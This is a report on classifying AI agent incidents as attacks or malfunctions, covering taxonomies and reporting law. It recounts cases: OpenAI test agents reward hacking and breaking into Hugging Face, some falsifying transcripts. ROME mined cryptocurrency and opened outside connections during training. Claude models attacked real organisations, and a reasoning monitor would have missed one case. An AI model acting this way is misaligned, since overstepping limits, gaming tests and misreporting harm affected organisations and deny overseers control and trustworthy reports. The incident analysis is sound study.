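The researchers had to base the network's probabilities on judgement, because experts reported few or no attacks on Dutch water infrastructure and the records of technical failures were confidential. Ten people with experience of industrial systems gave estimates, which the researchers averaged with equal weight. They then tested the network on two invented scenarios. In the first, the sensor was hard to reach and badly maintained, and it worked again after cleaning, so the network gave a higher probability to a failure. In the second, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and another sensor also gave wrong readings, so the network gave a higher probability to an attack.

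Both answers are sensible, but they mainly show that the network reflects the experts' input. The researchers could not test it on a real floodgate, and they left open how much an operator should trust its answer.

The layered structure also works well for agents. The top layer could include whether strangers can write to anything the agent reads, whether its memory accepts unreviewed notes, and whether a recent compaction dropped a rule. The bottom layer could include the trace, the reruns and the commit history. Filling in the network before examining the evidence would make investigators say how likely each result is under both explanations. This would help because, after a deletion, it's easy to treat any odd line of text as proof of an attack.

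The numbers don't carry over to AI agents, and some of the tests mean something different. A second sensor that is also wrong makes an attack more likely, since two sensors probably wouldn't fail independently at the same time. If a second agent reads the same README and also deletes the database, that suggests the README caused the deletion, but not that an attacker wrote it. Rerunning an agent is also a less direct test than cleaning a sensor, because the agent may delete the database in only some runs. Expert estimates would go out of date faster too, because a model update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

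The floodgate network also allows only two answers, attack or failure. An agent can be under attack and make a serious mistake of its own in the same session, so a network for agents would need at least one more answer, for cases where both happened.

### The Hugging Face intrusion from both sides

In July 2026, two companies investigated the Hugging Face intrusion for several days without knowing they were looking at the same event. Hugging Face had the traces of a break-in, and OpenAI had the agents responsible.

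Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It didn't know which model was involved, but suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. It called whoever was responsible "the attacker" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

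Hugging Face correctly concluded that agents had carried out the intrusion, but wrongly assumed that an attacker was directing them. A criminal's agents and a company's runaway test could both have collected credentials and moved through the same systems, so the logs did little to distinguish between the two. Hugging Face therefore relied mostly on the fact that intrusions usually have people behind them, which was reasonable. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents going on the offensive without authorisation. Hugging Face would have needed the agents' instructions, which OpenAI had, to learn that no attacker was directing them.

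OpenAI had seen warning signs before the intrusion began. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity in the company's research environment. Responders correctly linked the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and saw that the agents were using an internal software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

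The repository became unavailable late on 4 July after heavy use by the agents, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the repository offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not yet realise that the message board was significant. The company now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

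The responders made a different mistake from Hugging Face's. In June they correctly traced the activity to agents in a test, but they underestimated what those agents might do next. The behaviour may have seemed less alarming than an intruder's because the agents were supposed to be hacking something. Activity correctly diagnosed as a malfunction can still be dangerous, and within two weeks agents in these tests had broken into Hugging Face.

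Even after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI didn't connect the two events. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, but they saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

The link emerged on 20 July from three matches. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an account that the agents had used on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

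The credentials alone were limited evidence of a common source, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. OpenAI writes only that the match made it possible the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the outside account are much harder to explain by coincidence. With all three, a common source became by far the best explanation.

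These matches established whose agents were responsible, but not whether a person had told them to attack. The evidence on that question came from the agents' transcripts and training. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. One would expect this pattern if the agents were cheating because their tasks were impossible. A person directing an attack on Hugging Face would have had no obvious reason to recruit mainly agents with impossible tasks.

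The accounts differ somewhat on motive. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports OpenAI's first explanation, that the models went to "extreme lengths" to get the test solution. OpenAI's later technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR considers this a less important motive than learning how the test's scorer worked, because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. METR read the agents' raw reasoning, although agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Either motive would make this reward hacking, so the disagreement doesn't affect the verdict.

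Many of the agents also acted on messages from other agents. OpenAI lists these messages as one of three causes, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. A tracing tool might well have traced an agent's part in the attack to a post on the message board and reported a prompt injection. But another agent had written the post, not a person, so this was still a malfunction.

When OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. The companies' first accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, so someone comparing only those accounts could reasonably have wondered whether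 there had been two intrusions.

### ROME and the firewall

A research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba also began by looking for an ordinary security problem. The team was training ROME, a coding agent, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the alerts included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

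The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. This was sensible, since people often break into servers to steal computing power. The researchers called an urgent meeting, and they kept investigating when the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* describes the team as having written off the alerts, which makes their response sound more casual than it was.

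They then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the records of ROME's training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs showed the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine. The team reports that the agent had not been told to do any of this and did not need to for its tasks, and concludes that the behaviour was a side effect of training.

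The match in timing is strong evidence that ROME generated the traffic, because an intruder working separately on the same servers would have had no reason to act only when the agent was running code. The timing is weaker evidence about why the agent did it. The team's point about the tasks covers only what the prompts asked for, but a coding agent also reads files and tool output. Many of ROME's tasks came from public code repositories, so one of them could conceivably have contained a planted instruction.

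Mining is easier to check than a deletion because the proceeds have to go to some account. If the mining account or the outside machine belonged to a stranger, somebody may have steered the agent. If the agent created the account itself or entered an address that didn't work, a malfunction is much more likely. Rerunning the agent from just before the mining began, with the repository's text replaced, would also help.

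The behaviour happened during training, but Live Science reported that it "wasn't seen in the training stage". The researchers saw no sign of it in their measurements of training progress, so the first warning came from a firewall. An investigator relying on the news report might have looked for an attacker who tampered with the agent after its release.

### Anthropic's changing account

In Anthropic's case, there was never much doubt that the harm was unintended, but there was a question of how much of the blame belonged to the test and how much to the models. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' task was to retrieve hidden text by breaking into a fictional target. Their prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected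 them to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that those systems were part of the exercise. The evidence for that belief was mainly the models' written reasoning.

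The explanation then changed twice. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, and wrote that it should not have relied only on what the models said. By then it had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it had not yet studied as closely.

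Much of the new evidence came from reruns. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. If that belief explained its conduct, strong evidence that the environment was real should have made it stop. Researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

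The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the incident. That suggests the outputs contained enough evidence to tell, and that something about the task or the session had biased the model's interpretation. The company examined the model's internal activity too, but found only weak signs that its statements didn't match its internal state.

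Reruns also changed the explanations for the other two models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that its most recent model, an internal research model, stopped when it realised its target was real. When researchers resampled that run, the model continued the attack in most samples, so its stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its main fault seems to have been failing to check what it was allowed to do.

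The faulty setup still mattered. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But in the UK institute's test, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic reports that the model's unsanctioned actions still affected real people and organisations. The tests differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it makes it hard to blame the incidents on the faulty setup alone.

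Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated, much the same mistake as in the July report.

### A scale of verdicts

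Investigators need more than two possible verdicts, because the evidence may support one explanation without settling the matter.

| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Confirmed attack | A person's instruction or tampering caused the harm, and independent evidence shows that the person intended it |
| Probable attack | Planted text or tampering very likely caused the harm, and the circumstances suggest bad intent, but the person's identity or purpose is uncertain |
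| Mixed | A person attacked through the agent, and the agent also caused separate harm that the attacker neither requested nor foresaw |
| Undetermined | Important evidence is missing, or the evidence fits an attack and a malfunction about equally well |
| Probable malfunction | A nearly complete record contains no sign of an attacker, and specific evidence supports an innocent cause, but some route for an attack remains unchecked |
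| Confirmed malfunction | Investigators know where the agent's instructions came from, nobody behind them intended the harm, tests support a specific fault, and checks of the other routes found no attacker |

Bayes' rule can help investigators choose between "probable" and "undetermined". "Probable" is reasonable if the same explanation remains much more likely than the others under every plausible prior. But a high probability alone isn't enough to call an explanation "confirmed". If 99% of an agent's past deletions were malfunctions, an investigator could assign a 99% probability of malfunction to a new deletion without examining it.

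"Mixed" should be a narrow category. Nearly every successful injection exploits some weakness in the agent, so a weakness alone doesn't make an attack mixed. Suppose a planted line tells the agent to email a customer list to a stranger, and the agent also deletes the database because a summary left out the user's instruction not to. The verdict is mixed if the agent, rerun without the planted line, no longer sends the email but still deletes the database, and restoring the user's instruction prevents the deletion. Anthropic's incidents combined a faulty test with reckless models, but neither fault involved an attacker, so the incidents were malfunctions with two causes.

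The Hugging Face intrusion meets the standard for a confirmed malfunction. OpenAI knows what it asked the agents to do, their raw reasoning shows why they acted, and the training records help to explain how they learned such behaviour. The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth also meet the standard. Anthropic hasn't found the origin of Mythos 5's reasoning, but confirming a malfunction requires only identifying a specific fault, not tracing its full history. ROME is only a probable malfunction because no one has yet ruled out planted text in what the agent read.

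If the tampered Amazon Q extension had deleted someone's files, the verdict would be "probable attack". An outsider certainly planted the instructions, but claims to have made them defective on purpose. The README case is undetermined if the only evidence is that the suspect line made deletion more likely in reruns.

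## Classifying the incident when intent is unknown

Investigators who can't tell whether an attacker or a maintainer wrote the line in the README still have to classify the deletion. Many of the available categories assume an attacker, so choosing one can mean guessing who wrote it. Researchers who study computer failures faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and they dealt with it by treating malice as a separate question.

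### Faults, malice and intent

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) combines the vocabulary of people who study accidents with that of people who study attacks. In its terms, a failure occurs when a system delivers something other than correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the error's "adjudged or hypothesized cause". On this definition, identifying a fault is a judgement that new evidence may change.

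"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" classifies a fault by eight criteria: when it arose, whether it came from inside or outside the system, whether people or nature caused it, whether it is in hardware or software, whether the person responsible had a malicious objective, whether they acted deliberately, whether they were competent, and how long the fault lasts. With two possible values for each criterion, there would be 256 combinations, but the paper finds only 31 of them likely. Some criteria don't apply to every fault. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray has no objective behind it.

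A malicious fault is one that a person introduces to cause harm. Nonmalicious faults can be mistakes, which the person isn't aware of making, or bad decisions, which are deliberate but not meant to cause harm. For example, an operator might break a procedure to cope with an unexpected situation without realising the consequences. After an incident, people easily confuse "deliberate" with "malicious". A user who turns off an agent's confirmation prompts to save time has acted deliberately, but this shouldn't be classified as an attack.

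In the README case, an attacker's line and a maintainer's note are both faults that a person introduced from outside the agent, and the main difference between them is the writer's objective. Both need a vulnerability to cause harm, which the paper defines as an internal fault that enables an external one to do harm. Here, the vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. An investigator can therefore record the vulnerability and the outside origin, and leave the objective undetermined.

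Avižienis and colleagues use "attack" only for a malicious external fault, but they define security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, a system's state. Because that definition doesn't include an attacker, an unauthorised deletion is a security failure whoever caused it.

The scheme is less helpful when the agent itself goes wrong. It is based on the objectives of developers and of people who interact with the system, but when an agent deletes records to pass a test, no person has decided to delete them. One could call the deletion an unintended fault from the model's training, but that label would also cover most of what agents do wrong.

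### Catalogues of attacks

The American research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, which it describes as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, based on observed attacks and on demonstrations by security teams. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, the entry for the persistence tactic begins "The adversary is trying to maintain their foothold".

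MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* is the technique that most closely matches the database deletion. It covers adversaries who use an agent's tool to destroy data and so interrupt access to systems and services. If the maintainer wrote the line, there was no adversary and the technique doesn't apply, even though the agent used the same tool to destroy the same data.

AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also assumes there is an attacker. According to a summary by Cisco, it sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy, with misuse as a fourth objective for generative AI. A deleted database could be an attack on availability or on integrity. To choose between them, an investigator would have to know what the attacker wanted, which is harder to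 establish than whether there was an attacker.

Both schemes exist to help defenders think about attacks, so neither is at fault here. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The problem arises when an organisation uses a catalogue of attacks to sort its incidents, because it then counts every incident it files there as an attack and leaves out the rest.

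### OWASP and Microsoft

OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agents in December 2025, developed with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, gives short definitions. ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attackers manipulating what an agent reads to alter its goals. ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and acts independently. The slides list repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components as possible causes.

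ASI10 can therefore include both attacks and malfunctions. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, explains that the category concerns what happens after an agent begins to diverge, not the intrusion that may have started it. The lesson makes a fair case for this focus, since a company has to contain such an agent whatever caused the divergence. But this makes a count of rogue agents a poor measure of how many attacks occurred. An investigator also still has to choose between ASI10 and ASI01, which depends partly on whether an attacker was involved.

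Even well-known incidents can fit more than one category. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) gives Amazon Q as an example of ASI02, Tool Misuse, although an intruder's prompt inside a product would also fit the list's supply chain category. It puts the Replit deletion under Rogue Agents, which it associates with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", while Cisco classifies the deletion as Excessive Agency. The OWASP label suggests a motive that the public evidence hardly supports. The slides also say that the agent hallucinated a maintenance task for itself, which doesn't match SaaStr's account of empty query results.

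Microsoft's taxonomy has covered both safety and security failures since *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* introduced it in 2025, so it can classify a deletion that involved no attacker. The June 2026 revision focuses more on attacks because it draws on a year in which Microsoft's own testers attacked agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists seven new failure modes, six of which involve an adversary or a compromised or abused component. The exception is an agent revealing its tools or system prompt, which can happen just because someone asks.

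One of the seven is goal hijacking, in which adversarial instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal. The README's line could fit this if an attacker wrote it, but not if the maintainer did. Another is session context contamination, in which data that an adversary introduces early in a session biases the agent's later reasoning. Microsoft found this highly effective and hard to detect, because neither the data nor any single step looks clearly anomalous. An investigator who applied the definition strictly would need evidence of an adversary, but this kind of attack leaves little.

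### Cisco's line between hijacking and drift

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argued that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the problem. Cisco's second version, nine months after the first, comes closer than the other schemes to separating what caused an agent's conduct from whether an attacker was present.

Cisco's taxonomy merges prompt injection and jailbreaking into one category, Goal Hijacking, because researchers would probably disagree about which of the two the hardest cases belong to. It also adds a category called Agentic Autonomy Failures for agents that diverge "without an identifiable external instruction", which includes Excessive Agency, Goal Drift and Reward Hacking. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, the case belongs under Goal Hijacking.

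An investigator who has found the line in the README can apply this rule without knowing who wrote the line. But a maintainer's honest note then counts as hijacking. Most readers will take "hijacking" to mean an attack, especially because Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* describes the taxonomy as organised by attackers' objectives.

The word "identifiable" causes a deeper problem. Suppose on Monday the investigators have a log with the README's path but not its contents. They find no instruction to delete anything, so they file the case under Agentic Autonomy Failures. On Friday somebody recovers the old file, which contains the line about resetting the database, and reruns show that the line probably led to the deletion. The investigators move the case to Goal Hijacking, although nothing about the deletion has changed.

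"Identifiable" could instead mean that a perfect record would reveal an instruction. The category would then be the same on Monday and Friday, but nobody could have known on Monday which category applied. So either the label depends on the logs, or the investigator can't always assign it.

This can seriously distort statistics. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents in which an agent pursued the wrong goal, 60 of them caused by outside instructions. The first company can find all 60 instructions in its logs, but the second can find only 30.

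| | Goal Hijacking | Goal Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Company with complete logs | 60 | 40 |
| Company whose logs reveal half the instructions | 30 | 70 |

The second company seems to have half as many hijackings as the first and much less reliable agents. If it improves its logs and the next year is otherwise the same, its reported hijackings will double and its reported drift will fall by 43%. Managers might wrongly conclude that attacks had increased and the agents had become more reliable.

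To get its categories applied consistently, Cisco writes a specification of more than 300 lines for each technique, with worked examples and rulings on hard cases, and has language models read all of it each time they classify something. In tests on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, Cisco found that two leading models disagreed on up to 66 of 1,000 conversations when they had only a paragraph-long definition, and on fewer than 3 with the full specification. The results are plausible, though they come from a company that sells the product. A detailed specification can't make up for missing evidence, because two models that read the same incomplete log can agree and both be wrong.

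### One deletion under six schemes

The table shows how each scheme would classify the database deletion if the README's old contents were lost. Investigators would then know that the agent deleted the data and that its user had asked only for a diagram, but not whether the agent had read an instruction to delete the data or who might have written one.

| Scheme | If an attacker planted an instruction | If nobody outside gave one | Does it force a guess? |
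|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Malicious external fault | Nonmalicious fault, probably internal | **Yes**, for the fault, but not for calling it a security failure |
| MITRE ATLAS | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | No entry | **Yes** |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attack on availability or integrity | Outside the scheme | **Yes**, about the attacker and the objective |
| OWASP | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | ASI10, Rogue Agents | **Yes**, although ASI10 also accepts compromised agents |
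| Microsoft | Goal Hijacking | A safety failure | **Yes** |
| Cisco | Goal Hijacking | An Agentic Autonomy Failure | **No**, if "identifiable" means "identified so far", but the label may change later |

If the line about resetting the database were then found but its author remained unknown, the incident would clearly count as Goal Hijacking under Cisco's scheme. The other schemes would still require a guess about whether the author was an attacker.

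### Why defenders want the attacker in the scheme

An attacker, unlike a malfunction, looks for gaps in a defence. If a company blocks the command that agents most often misuse, it may prevent most accidental deletions, but an attacker will try a different command. A team that plans only for the harms it has already seen will probably overlook this difference.

Some events matter only because of what an attacker could do next. Suppose an agent tells a stranger which tools it has and when it asks for approval. No data is lost, so a scheme based on harm might not record the event. But Microsoft reports that many of its testers' most damaging attacks depended on first extracting such details, often just by asking for them.

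The remedies differ too, as they did for Amazon Q and Replit. To protect against tampered components, Microsoft recommends checking the signature and origin of plugins before installing them, but a valid signature won't help when an agent misreads its task. For autonomy failures, Cisco recommends measures such as approval for consequential actions, stop conditions that the agent can't change, and independent checks of its results.

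The threat of arrest can deter attackers, and a warning about the account or text an attacker used can help other companies, but neither helps when an outdated setup guide caused the harm.

These are good reasons to record an attacker when there is evidence of one, but weaker reasons to include one in the definition of every category, because a company that labels a malfunction as an attack may pay for the wrong controls.

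### Sorting by authorisation

The alternative is to begin with what the agent was entitled to do. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that the same action can be legitimate or a breach depending on its context, and they propose four properties that a secure action must have. They illustrate them with a cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients:

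- **Task alignment** means that the agent as a whole still pursues an allowed task that the user set. It fails if the assistant, after reading that a recipe works best in a certain pan, adds the pan to the shopping cart.
- **Action alignment** means that each action serves the task. It fails if the assistant looks through the user's medical records when the user only wanted recipe suggestions.
- **Source authorisation** means that the agent takes instructions only from authenticated sources. It fails if text on a recipe website tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to use, and it does so.
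- **Data isolation** means that information goes only where permissions allow. It fails if the assistant mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

Since a user may ask the agent to follow an online recipe, Siu and colleagues allow an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the task. Writing T, A, S and D for the four properties in the order above, their definition amounts to

secure = T and A and (S or A) and D

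This has a consequence that the paper doesn't mention. A secure action must satisfy A in any case, and whenever A is true, "S or A" is true as well. The formula therefore reduces to

secure = T and A and D

so the source of an instruction never affects whether an action counts as secure. That conflicts with the paper's own example of the payment card, which it treats as a breach even though the purchase serves the task. The formula would let that purchase through. One could repair it by treating the choice of card as a separate decision that the user had not delegated.

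The shorter formula is convenient when intent is unknown, because an investigator can apply it using only the request and the action. Deleting the database did not serve the request for a diagram, so it was a breach whether an attacker, a maintainer or nobody asked for it.

The name of the breach still depends on the source. Siu and colleagues call it indirect prompt injection if the agent followed an unauthenticated source and the action didn't serve the task. They call it capability misuse if the agent stayed on its task but misused a tool it had permission to use, and task drift if it moved to a new objective without an outside command. To choose among these, an investigator has to determine which text the agent treated as an instruction, a problem they acknowledge is unsolved. Their definition of injection also doesn't require malice, so if the README counts as an unauthenticated source,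 the maintainer's note would make this an attack, as it would under AgentTracer's rule.

### Harm within permissions

An agent can do serious damage without exceeding its technical permissions, which makes the incident hard to classify under any scheme. Snyk describes a fictional agent called Indexer that reads a company's approved documents and maintains its search index. Indexer finds a page that looks like an internal memo, with advice to aim for broad coverage and treat engagement as the best sign of a document's value. It starts following links to documents outside the approved set, which its permissions allow. Because few people open security advisories, it later ranks them so low that an incident response team misses a warning about an active threat. Investigators find no exploit, malicious code or policy violation.

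In Snyk's story, somebody poisoned the memo, but a product team could have written the same words in good faith. A classification scheme that requires an attacker would include only the poisoned version. A scheme based on effects would treat both versions alike, if anyone noticed the effect. Nobody lost a file and no system crashed, so a register of deleted and leaked data would not include the incident.

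Authorisation works better, provided it means more than access. Indexer's owner had approved certain document stores, so Indexer went beyond its task when it followed links elsewhere, even though the system allowed it. Its ranking of the advisories is harder to judge. Its owner wanted it to score relevance, and may never have decided whether engagement was an acceptable measure. In that case, the right entry for authorisation might be "unknown", as it often is for intent.

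In 2012, before AI agents, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital left old code running on one of its servers, and the firm's automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Snyk points out that there was no attacker and that every trade was technically valid and authorised. A permissions check would have found nothing wrong. But it was obvious that the firm had lost money and that nobody there had wanted those trades.

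An authorisation scheme can also miss an attack. Suppose an administrator who is authorised to delete customer records has an agent delete them out of spite. The instruction comes from an authenticated user, the deletion serves the task the user set, and no data goes anywhere it shouldn't. Unless the company has told the agent to refuse such tasks, all four properties seem to hold, and investigators can identify the attack only by asking about the administrator's intent.

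### A record with separate fields

None of these questions covers every case, so it makes sense to record the answers separately. Part of Cisco's scheme already does something like this. When its models classify a conversation, they score whether the user tried to cause harm separately from whether harmful material appeared. Similarly, a verified rollback that fully restores the data may remove Cisco's label for the outcome of an agent's failure, but the breach of authorisation stays on record.

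The table applies the idea to the deleted database, on the assumption that the team restored the data from a backup on the first day, and later recovered the README and did enough reruns to test the line.

| Field | What to record | On the first day | After the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | What the agent destroyed, disclosed or changed, and whether anyone has restored it | Database deleted, then restored | No change |
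| Authorisation | Whether the user or operator permitted the action, and which limit it broke | Not permitted, because the user asked only for a diagram | No change |
| Technical cause | What led the agent to act | Unknown | The README's line about resetting the database |
| Intent | Whether a person wanted the harm | Unknown | Unknown |
| Confidence | How sure the investigator is of each entry above, and why | High for effect and authorisation, unknown for the rest | High for effect and authorisation, fairly high for cause, unknown for intent |

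Each entry in the record needs its own confidence rating. A single rating of "medium" would make the deletion sound doubtful and the intent sound partly established. The record should also keep earlier entries with their dates. If the cause changes from "unknown" to a line in the README, readers can then see that investigators learned more about the same incident and won't think it was reclassified as a new kind.

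The existing taxonomies remain useful because an analyst can work out their labels from the record. An ATLAS technique applies only if the intent field identifies an attacker. Cisco's division between hijacking and autonomy failures depends on the technical cause, so the analyst should not apply either label until the cause is known. If a new version of a taxonomy changes its categories, the analyst can relabel old cases without investigating them again.

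People may not fill in the fields independently. In Cisco's tests, human labellers tended to file a conversation under one category when they should have judged each category separately. An investigator who has already decided there was an attack may similarly see a breach of authorisation where there was none. It would help to fill in effect and authorisation first, from the request and the logs, and intent last.

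### Keeping "unknown" from becoming the default

If a form offers "unknown", people may choose it whenever a question is difficult or the answer is embarrassing. A company might well prefer an unknown cause to admitting that its agent malfunctioned, and a busy investigator might prefer it to another week of reruns. This is a reasonable worry, and the best protection is to require a reason for the entry:

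- If nobody has looked yet, the record should name the person responsible and a date for review.
- If the evidence is missing, the record should state what is missing and who might still have it. Several cases with the same gap would show the company what to start logging.
- If the evidence fits more than one explanation, the record should list the explanations and give a rough range of probability for each.

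"Unknown" should be much rarer in some fields than in others. A company can usually tell what it lost and what the user asked for, so many unknown effects would suggest that people were avoiding the question. But unknown intent will be common as long as agents read text from people nobody can identify.

Removing the "unknown" option from an incident form wouldn't give investigators any more evidence. Suppose the evidence shows that 20 of a company's 100 incidents were attacks and 30 were malfunctions, but doesn't settle the other 50. If the form allows only those two answers and staff choose "malfunction" whenever they can't find an attacker, the company will report that 20% of its incidents were attacks. With "unknown" as an option, it will report that the share is between 20% and 70%. That range is wide but correct, and the company can use it to measure the value of better logs. If better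 logs settled 40 of the 50 undecided cases, the range would shrink from 50 percentage points to 10.

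## Recording and reporting before the cause is known

A company may have to report an incident within 24 hours, weeks before its investigators can explain it. It can usually list the cause and intent as "unknown", because under most of the main reporting laws the duty to report depends on what happened to the data or the service, not on whether anyone intended it.

### Whether the duty depends on malice

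The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. It defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. If an agent leaks confidential records, that is an incident whether an attack or a malfunction caused it. The organisation must report the incident if it is significant, meaning it caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss, or considerable damage to other people.

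In the first report, an early warning, the organisation must state "where applicable" whether it suspects that "unlawful or malicious acts" caused the incident. The directive doesn't specify how strong the suspicion must be.

For some companies, suspicion also affects whether they have to report at all. A 2024 EU regulation sets out which incidents at cloud providers and similar businesses are significant enough to report. A cloud provider must report any compromise of its service's data that it suspects resulted from a malicious action. Otherwise, it must report a compromise only if it affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller, or if it meets one of the regulation's general tests, such as a large financial loss. A provider that can't tell whether someone steered its agent may therefore have to decide whether it suspects malice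 before it knows whether it must report.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers accidents as well as attacks. It applies to breaches of security that lead to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure" of personal data, or access to it. EU regulators' guidance gives emails sent to the wrong person as one example.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, which can include accidents as well as attacks. Its definition of an incident begins with "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it said that "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence" and gave the example of a company that exposes customer data by accident.

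The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is harder to apply because it covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority". A criminal's break-in clearly fits that description, but an agent that misreads a request while using credentials its owner gave it may not. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a rule that would cover most substantial incidents "regardless of cause", but the agency kept the phrase about lawful authority in the underlying definition. The final rule may settle the question. It went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that it was still pending.

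Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to harms such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so this restriction will be of little use until they apply. Article 55 separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

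California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

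Only the first of these closely resembles an ordinary attack. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct that occurs without meaningful human oversight and would be a crime such as theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The law can therefore cover a theft by an agent without anyone having to decide whether an agent can intend to steal.

| Rule | Does the duty depend on malice? | First deadline | Position in December 2026 |
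|---|---|---|---|
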